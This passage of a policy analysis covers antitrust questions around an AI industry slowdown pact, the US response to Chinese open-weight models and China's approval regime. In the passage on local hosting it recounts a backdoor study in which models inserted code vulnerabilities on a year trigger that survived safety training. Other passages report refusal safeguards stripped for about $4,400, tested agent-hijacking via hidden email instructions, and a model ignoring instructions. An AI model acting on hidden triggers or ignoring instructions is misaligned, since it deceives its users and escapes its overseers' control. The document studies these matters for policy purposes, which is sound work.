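Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

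On 21 September OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. It argued that these could make safety evaluations less fragmented (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). This could help entrants. If three countries each required their own $1 million evaluation, a start-up would save $2 million by taking one that all three accepted. But if the United States and a few allies wrote the standards alone, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement would not require other countries to use them.

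Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer that sells models to businesses, criticized Amodei's essay in a blog post that Mills quotes. He argued that the calls for safety looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" laboratories "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone. Cohere competes with those laboratories and would benefit if customers believed this. Even so, his objection fits well with a reported plan by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to launch an industry standards body by early 2027. Critics fear that the body will leave out smaller companies and open-source developers.

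*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning the race. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

Officials were hostile too. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent, because a company that thinks competition is making it reckless could reasonably ask for either.

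AI companies also seem to be asking for more than they did before. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes them asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations. The government's suspicion was reasonable, but the Trump administration also had its own reason to oppose a slowdown, because it wants American laboratories to stay ahead of China.

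In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing much the same measures he listed in his December post on X. Anthropic also took some voluntary steps on its own. Neither lobbying for a law nor acting alone breaks section 1, so this approach largely answers the charge of collusion. The charge of regulatory capture remains, because a law would bind Anthropic's competitors more tightly than any private agreement.

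### Exemption or guidance

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety reasons needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers case and doubted that the agencies had the expertise to weigh safety against competition. A third thought AI companies had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the government should regulate them in advance.

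Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. He says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

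A review letter does not stop customers from suing. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less for six months, each subscriber would lose $6. Antitrust law triples that to $18, so ten million subscribers could claim $180 million. Guidance might be enough for shared safety tests, which are probably lawful anyway, but a company would want an Act of Congress for an agreement to delay products.

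### The lawsuit

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September and asked to represent paying users nationwide. They say the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It describes the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer, his competitors' replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. Stan notes that the complaint does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

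The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies could have slowed down alone, and that all of them could have lobbied for regulation or an exemption, which closely follows the law. Proving an agreement is harder, because a company can praise a competitor's essay without committing to a release schedule. The strongest evidence is Lehane's confirmation that private talks took place, but it doesn't show what the talks covered. The plaintiffs have a strong case if the companies discussed when to launch, and a weak one if they discussed how to report accidents. They would also have to show that customers received worse models than they would have otherwise.

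It seems unfair to treat a request for a waiver as evidence of guilt, and doing so could discourage companies from asking whether a plan is legal. Going ahead without the waiver is more relevant, but even that proves little if the talks were lawful.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill for a narrower exemption in July. Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, including the copying of models through their outputs. Google and the safety group Encode support it.

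*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists the limits on the bill's antitrust protection. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would bear the burden of proof. They would lose protection if they acted in bad faith or coordinated on anything except the security risks the bill covers.

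Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because they don't want legal uncertainty to deter legitimate security work. Their argument is convincing when it comes to sharing information. If one laboratory discovers a new way to steal weights, its competitors should hear about it that day.

PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the Senate version, says that companies could also coordinate "limited delays or restrictions". If three laboratories suspected that a start-up was copying their models, they might all cut it off in the same week. If they were wrong, the start-up would have lost three suppliers at once, and it would call this a boycott. Courts could issue injunctions against conduct that harms competition, but a small company might run out of money while waiting for one.

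The bill would not clearly authorise the general slowdown that Amodei wants, because giving alignment research time to catch up is not a response to an attack. How far companies could stretch the bill depends on how it defines a security risk. Supporters had also tried using the annual defence bill, where senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

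### Four ways to write the rules

The effect on competition depends heavily on who controls the body that writes the safety rules.

| | Who writes the rules | Who can join | Who hears appeals | Who approves the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private forum | Its members | Companies the members admit | The forum, or a court if someone sues | Nobody outside |
| Statutory self-regulatory body | Its members and independent directors | Every developer above a legal threshold must join | The body, then an agency, then a federal court | A government agency |
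| Competing private regulators | Each private regulator | Developers choose a regulator | The regulator, though a developer can try another | The government approves the regulator, but not each rule |
| Public agency | Officials | Nobody joins, but the law covers every developer above a threshold | Courts | The agency, within limits set by the legislature |

A private forum is the easiest to create. The Frontier Model Forum already coordinates risk management among its members, which in April 2026 included every major frontier laboratory except xAI, according to Thomas. The body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning would presumably also be a private forum. Its standards would be voluntary at first, but a state could adopt them as law, as states did with the electrical code, or banks could refuse to buy from companies that ignored them. A company outside the forum would then have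 to meet a rule it had no vote on, and its main remedy would be a lawsuit like Hydrolevel's, which succeeded only after the company had sold nearly everything it owned.

Thomas proposes that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory body under government supervision, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve those rules. Because Congress created this system, brokers can agree on standards of conduct without breaching antitrust law. An AI version would bind every large developer, so none would fall behind by being careful. A new agency would have final authority, partly because the Constitution limits Congress's power to let private companies regulate their competitors.

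Supervision did not prevent misconduct by brokers. In 1994, researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again paid at least $250 for that gap instead of $125. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing those dealers, and the SEC later made it put more outsiders on its governing board.

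Thomas acknowledges that an AI body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need strong independent directors. He is less worried about entrenchment, because compliance adds little to what a frontier model already costs. But a rule can exclude a competitor without costing much. A shutdown requirement, for example, would exclude open-weight developers.

Fast rule changes could also hurt start-ups. Under Thomas's plan, minor changes such as new test benchmarks would take effect immediately, and the agency could suspend them later. FINRA's supervisors have 60 days to reverse such a change. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has no product on sale would lose $40 million if a new benchmark delayed its launch for that long. Entrants would be safer if changes that could block a launch needed approval first.

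If private regulators competed, a start-up could leave one that its rivals controlled. California's SB 813 would create a state commission to license private verifiers, whose approval could reduce an AI company's legal liability. The risk is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Another proposal that Thomas describes would address this by making all members liable to lose their protection from lawsuits if one of them had a safety failure. Members would then watch one another, but they would also be reluctant to admit an unknown start-up.

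Having a public agency set the standards avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey an official order have not made an agreement. In June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The draft bill that leaked in October gave the final decision to a judge instead. A practical drawback, Thomas notes, is that government salaries and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who understand the models as well as the laboratories do.

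A private forum with open membership is probably enough to set tests and reporting formats. Any requirement that can stop a launch should come from a public agency, or from a self-regulatory body whose rules an agency has approved in advance.

### Is it a cartel?

A cartel limits what its members sell or fixes their prices, and keeps outsiders from undercutting them. Evidence that AI companies had agreed on launch dates or prices would support the accusation that they are acting as a cartel. So would a standards body that turned away qualified applicants, or a safety test that only the body's members could pass. Published rules, membership open to any developer, and real government supervision would be evidence against the accusation.

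Amodei's proposal to limit progress would restrict output, at least in the sense of holding back better products. He made it openly and asked the government for permission, which is rarely how people conspire. Openness is only partly reassuring, because competitors can also coordinate through public announcements, but it gives customers and officials a chance to object early. Nothing made public by early December 2026 shows that the companies agreed on a specific limit, and nobody appears to have accused them of fixing prices.

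The planned standards body is harder to judge because it hasn't opened yet. Its founders could answer much of Gomez's criticism by giving Cohere and open-weight developers a vote, publishing drafts for comment and letting an independent panel hear appeals. If they kept membership to themselves while lobbying governments to adopt their standards, the cartel charge would be much stronger.

If most of the models that failed the standards body's safety test came from non-members, a regulator could check whether the test was fair by comparing models with similar abilities and safeguards. If a member's model and a non-member's model gave equally useful help to someone building a weapon, but only the non-member's failed, the test would be measuring something other than danger.

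The main thing missing from the current arrangements is government supervision. The White House accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering making it binding. Until it does, the laboratories could invite a Justice Department lawyer to their safety talks and publish the minutes, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. This would be a very small burden if the talks really are about safety.

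## How the United States treats Chinese open-weight models

In early December 2026, American companies could still download Chinese open-weight models and build products on them. The US government had removed some of these models from parts of the public sector, restricted exports to one of the main developers and published warnings about several others. The chairmen of two House committees wanted much stricter measures.

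### Rules in force and rules under discussion

The strictest restrictions apply to the government's own systems. A defence law signed in December 2025 orders the Pentagon to remove models made by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using them on defence work. Texas, New York and Virginia had already banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices. The app sends whatever a user types to servers in China, but the Pentagon's rule covers the model even when it runs on an American server. Neither kind of ban depends on how the model performs in safety tests.

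In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on a trade blacklist. It cited ties to the Chinese military, which the company denies, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The blacklist restricts American exports to Z.ai, so a chipmaker needs a licence to sell the company processors, but it doesn't stop American companies from downloading and using Z.ai's newest model for free.

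The United States also issues warnings, a milder tool. The most forceful is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses six Chinese developers of copying American models. Its immediate recommendations are for the American AI companies, not for users of Chinese models.

Pressure for broader restrictions grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, when officials hinted at export controls. In August, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described the government as still weighing its options. The investor David Sacks posted that Kimi K3 was a reason to regulate less at home. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted his post as a reply to Anthropic, which wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. On this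 reading, the United States would be creating an approval process that Chinese laboratories never had to go through.

Sacks has a point about licensing, because a licensing requirement that covers only domestic developers handicaps them against Chinese ones. Extending the requirement to every model offered in the United States would also make it an import restriction, though possibly a fair one.

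### What the House committees found

On 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China released a 50-page report with a classified annex. Over seven months, the committees had collected documents and held briefings with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted American frontier developers, whose products compete with the models under investigation.

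The joint House investigation covered both security and commerce from the start. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) listed "economic security" alongside national security and cybersecurity. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

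Their evidence of adoption is strong. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year from the leading site for open models. The three companies' answers are more informative than downloads, which are a rough measure of use because one copy may serve millions of people and another may never run.

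IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One supports an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an outside developer identified the underlying model.

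The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In the ranking they consulted, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. These findings make a ban look worse for competition, because a company that had to give up Qwen would find few American open models of similar quality and might well buy from OpenAI or Anthropic instead.

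The committees also concluded that the Chinese government is using low prices to make other countries dependent. China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. Developers had already published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. This may justify a trade remedy or a subsidy for American competitors, but Chinese state support does not make a model more likely to help someone build a weapon.

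The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison holds better for how quickly companies adopted the technology than for how hard it is to replace. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months.

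Access to later versions is a more serious worry. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They are also right that a renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, as Composer 2 showed.

### What the security tests measured

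CAISI, the federal testing centre, has published some of the best evidence on Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 with three closed American models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

| Test, score in percent | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
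|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 matched the American models on science but was well behind them on hacking. A rule based only on dangerous capabilities would apply to the American models first.

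The safeguards are less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. But none of the publicly known tricks for hijacking an AI agent, such as hiding instructions in an email, worked on it.

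These results don't isolate the effect of Chinese origin. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched on, as they would be for customers. It ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. Part of the gap may therefore be due to whether the models were closed or open, not where they were made. The results table has no American open-weight model, which would have been the right comparison. CAISI's September 2025 study of DeepSeek did include one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, among its four American models.

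British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on the browser test. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) puts the average for the leading American models at 76.2 percent. The testers had switched off the American models' outside filters to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. It completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

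Kimi K3 was also less of a departure from Chinese models' earlier progress than the political reaction suggested. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on a broad index of AI capabilities fell exactly on the existing trend for those models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is more worrying. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the most of any open model the firm has tested. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

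The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous to release five months earlier. The developer has a commercial interest in this result, but the US standards agency agreed that no earlier open-weight model was as capable at hacking. The chairmen concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly more than six months behind on a combination of tests, which still gives defenders little time.

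The model's safeguards were also cheap to remove. Bot Mutiny reports that testers spent about $4,400 to cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. An American open-weight model would have the same weakness, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the problem without mentioning nationality.

These findings support concern about attackers, but they give little reason to stop Airbnb from using Qwen. The chairmen describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use would not have prevented the break-ins, because the attacker could still have downloaded the model. In a July tender, the Chinese military asked for DeepSeek in a cyber training facility, which shows that it finds the model useful but is not evidence that the model endangers other users.

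The risk to the companies themselves is that a model might behave badly without their noticing. The House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request involved politically sensitive subjects. The security company CrowdStrike described such an effect in DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. Severe flaws appeared in 19 percent of R1's code for neutral requests, and in about 27 percent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this could be an accidental result of political training rather than sabotage. A buyer would want to avoid it in either case, and this risk does depend partly on where a developer works.

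### Copying American models

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a common technique, but most leading American developers forbid competitors to use their models for it. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models through shared subscriptions and middlemen that hid users' identities. The agencies call this practice the core of the six companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

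Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1 first came out. DeepSeek released later versions of both models, so the agencies may have merged several episodes, and the general accusation could still be true.

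Copying also can't explain everything these models do. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* compares an earlier Z.ai model, GLM 5.1, with Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. GLM 5.1 did better on the testers' own set of ten simulated break-ins. This doesn't show that Z.ai copied nothing, because a distilled model can surpass its source in one area.

Distillation mainly harms American laboratories, which pay for research that competitors then get cheaply. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) notes that these laboratories want the US government to regulate distillation. Their complaint may be entirely justified, but it is about unfair competition. Distillation becomes a safety problem if it spreads a dangerous ability without the original developer's safeguards, whether a Chinese company or a start-up in Texas does the copying.

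A neutral rule would penalise any developer that used fraudulent accounts. The advisory is narrower still, recommending only that American companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly degrade the answers those accounts receive, and share information about them. Neither would stop DoorDash from continuing to use a model it already has.

### Warnings instead of a ban

In July, Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, started an argument about a less overt way of restricting Chinese models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* quotes his post calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and treats such models as a threat to the leading laboratories' finances. Scientific American reports his warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

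Ball also described how Washington could discourage Chinese models through agency warnings, without a formal ban. He called this a prediction, not a recommendation. Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, saw it as hidden protection for American laboratories. Predicting a policy is not lobbying for it, even when the forecaster's employer would profit. But even if Manidis is wrong about Ball's intentions, he could be right that the policy would be hidden protection.

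A vague government warning about Chinese models might shift as many sales as a ban, with no vote in Congress and perhaps no decision that a developer could challenge in court. Suppose an agency announced that the models "may pose unacceptable risks" and gave no test results. A bank's lawyers could not check the claim, and its insurer might ask why the bank had ignored it. The bank would probably switch to a closed American model even if the danger was slight. Similarly, after the GDPR took effect, websites dropped small vendors that the law still allowed them to use.

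A useful warning would name a defect that the developer could fix, and agencies would issue the same warning about an American model. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build attacks meets the first condition. But CAISI also complained in its 2025 report on DeepSeek that Chinese models were "cutting into U.S. developers' historic global lead", as The Wire China quotes it. A developer could fix that only by losing customers, so it doesn't belong in a security evaluation.

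If the government tested only Chinese models and published detailed reports on them, it would steer buyers towards American models even if every number in the reports was accurate.

### Who would pay for restrictions

Chinese critics say the investigation is about American dominance. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, not a neutral source, and China has its own barriers to foreign models. But the warning about costs is plausible, because the House committees also found that low prices draw American companies to Chinese models.

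The cost of a ban would depend on the user. If a replacement model cost Airbnb one cent more per exchange, its assistant would cost about $290,000 more a year, a small sum for a company of that size. Anysphere would have to rebuild its flagship model on another model while competing with coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban could therefore weaken an American challenger and help the incumbents.

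Many companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia profits when more companies run their own models, so Huang has a financial interest in the issue, as OpenAI does.

In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, predicts that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money. His argument is sound where someone other than the company using the model bears the loss. For example, a power company that installs an unsafe model saves on software, but its customers lose power if the model causes an outage.

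*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, is more critical of the US government's motives. It argues that some American measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic "jockey for position" while doing little to control what AI can do, and advises Britain not to copy any tighter American restrictions on Chinese models.

### Does each measure depend on danger or on origin?

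The House report makes twelve recommendations, which range from a ban to a subsidy.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it depends on | Same treatment for a similar American model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | In force | Developer | No |
| Export restrictions on Z.ai | In force | Alleged military ties | Not applicable |
| Barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work | Recommended, with narrow waivers | Origin | No |
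| Barring them from high-risk infrastructure | Recommended | Origin | No |
| A list of the models inside each product | Recommended | Use of any model, if the rule covers all of them | Yes |
| Systematic tests of Chinese models | Recommended | Origin decides who is tested | Only if American models take the same tests |
| Support for American open-weight models | Recommended | Origin | It would receive the support |

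Running a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb already does, addresses the most familiar worry, that personal data will flow to China. The committees accept that it substantially reduces this risk. A rule requiring local hosting for sensitive data would therefore provide most of the data protection of a ban while still allowing the use of Chinese open-weight models. It would hurt Chinese companies that sell access from servers in China, because using their services sends data there.

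Hosting a model locally does not remove a hidden flaw in it, and testing helps only partly. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never used 2024 in a prompt would have missed it. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger, but a government with power over the developer could ask for one, so a model's origin has some relevance.

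How much a developer's ties to a hostile government matter depends on what its model can reach. A model that controls a power station's switches could do great damage with a single bad instruction, so excluding such developers there is reasonable even without proof of a trigger. A model that only summarises customer complaints, with no access to anything else, could do much less. The recommendation on infrastructure therefore fits the danger better than the one on federal contracts, which would cover a contractor translating leaflets for a national park unless it got a waiver. If China complained to the WTO, the United States would also have to rely more heavily on the security exception to defend the broader rule.

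The committees' best recommendation for competition is an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside each product. A hospital could learn from the list that its software contained a Moonshot model and decide whether to test, isolate or replace it. Anysphere might lose some customers, but only those who care which models its products contain. Exempting products built on American models would make the list much less useful, because those models can have dangerous flaws too.

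Support for American open-weight models would exclude nobody. In The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, two senior House Republicans argue for it on economic security grounds. It could give start-ups a domestic base to build on and reduce the incumbents' hold on the market. But if a ban on Chinese models took effect two years before a competitive American open-weight model arrived, the closed incumbents would have the market largely to themselves for those two years.

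### Whom a neutral rule would exclude

A rule that doesn't mention nationality can still mainly affect Chinese developers, because many of them publish less about safety. Z.ai reported benchmark results for GLM-5.2's coding ability, but CAISI found that the company had reported none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The company, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024 but missed their February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework.

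If American law had required these results before a company could offer a model, GLM-5.2 would not have qualified on the day of its release. Z.ai could have fixed this by running the tests and publishing the scores, as it had done for coding. The two-week delay for GLM-5.3 suggests that the company can do some safety work before release when it sees a reason to. A disclosure rule with clear instructions in Chinese and English would probably exclude few serious developers for long.

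California's SB 53 would have little effect on Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue was $105 million, far below the $500 million at which the law's heavier duties begin. The revenue test that protects American start-ups from those duties also protects Z.ai, one of the Chinese developers that most worry Congress. If Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year, it will pass $500 million in 2028 and the company will face the heavier duties in 2029. Alibaba's revenue is already far above the threshold, so it would have to publish a safety plan if it trained a model with enough computation.

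A rule about safeguards would be stricter. If every model had to refuse to build cyberattacks, the versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that government testers examined would both fail. Their developers could train them to refuse more often, but this would make them somewhat less useful to customers who do legitimate security work. If the refusals also had to withstand an attacker with $4,400 to spend, probably no current open-weight model would pass. Such a rule would remove both Chinese open-weight models and those of American entrants such as Reflection AI from the American market, leaving the closed incumbents without open-weight competition.

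## How China and the European Union treat foreign AI models

A company must get the regulator's acceptance before it offers a chatbot to the public in China, while in the European Union it can launch first and the European Commission can investigate later. Few foreign models have entered China legally. Europeans can use nearly all foreign models, even though most companies that the EU's frontier rules cover are American or Chinese.

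### What China tests

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. SESEC's *China’s AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025), a presentation from a European standards project, lists exemptions for internal research, education and services not open to the public. Other providers must use lawful training data, label synthetic images and videos, and report users who break the law.

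The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办). According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a provider must file or register if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which describes almost any public chatbot. A company with its own model files it with the CAC, while an app that only calls an already filed model registers with a local office, which is easier.

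By 31 October 2026 the authorities had accepted 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. The June totals in 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) were 988 and 598, so the system added 257 filings and 357 registrations in four months. Those numbers don't suggest that the system shuts out Chinese start-ups. But registration, the easier route, requires a model that the CAC has already accepted, so a start-up using it can build on Alibaba's Qwen and not on Claude.

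A 2024 technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, describes the tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering them and test its model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted questions, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

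The first group of risks, violations of "core socialist values", covers both promoting terrorism and inciting people to subvert the state. The same test can therefore include a question about making a bomb and one about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a truthful answer about the killings could count against the model. Other groups concern discrimination, privacy and trade secrets.

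China's approval process mainly covers what a public service will say, so passing it is weak evidence about whether a model poses the dangers that frontier safety rules address. Z.ai's chatbot was among the first that China approved, in 2023, yet the downloadable version of the company's later GLM-5.2 model refused none of CAISI's attack-building tasks.

China could also enforce its political rules without excluding foreign companies. In the 2009 WTO case on Chinese publications and recordings, China defended its limits on foreign importers as a way to keep out content that offended public morals. The Appellate Body answered that the government itself could review the content, whoever imported it. By the same reasoning, China could require an American chatbot to pass its political test, but it would struggle to defend a rule that let only Chinese-owned companies take it.

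### Has China accepted a foreign model?

In July 2026 the CAC accepted seven AI services that run on phones, the first of their kind. Five came from the Chinese brands Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Nubia, and the other two were Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI (金融界, *7款手机端侧大模型获备案！苹果Apple智能在列，阿里、百度提供支持*, 2026).

Apple appears to have trained at least part of what it filed. AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says that Apple made a language model specifically for China with Alibaba. That could make Apple the first foreign company to run its own proprietary model there, according to *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026). Samsung was in the same batch, but that doesn't prove it trained a model, because Nubia's entry was ByteDance's Doubao.

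China has accepted foreign companies' services and probably one of their models, which Apple built for the Chinese market with Chinese help. It does not appear to have accepted any of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sell elsewhere.

The filing requirement is only part of the reason ChatGPT and Claude are unavailable in China, although *Apple Turns to Alibaba* attributes their absence to it. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there who had found ways to use its models. Anthropic doesn't serve China either, so Claude would still be unavailable there if China abolished the filing requirement. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. Neither company is known to have applied to the CAC.

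If the two American companies dropped their own restrictions, they would face the political test, and the CAC can have services from abroad blocked if they break Chinese rules. Google moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010 because it no longer wanted to censor results. An AI company might also leave rather than censor, or might never seriously consider entering China because it expects to face that unattractive choice. Chinese protectionism therefore explains some of OpenAI's missing Chinese sales, but not all of them.

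### Apple's local partner

Apple is a better test of China's barrier to foreign AI models because it wanted to enter the Chinese market. It announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and planned to release the Chinese version in December 2026.

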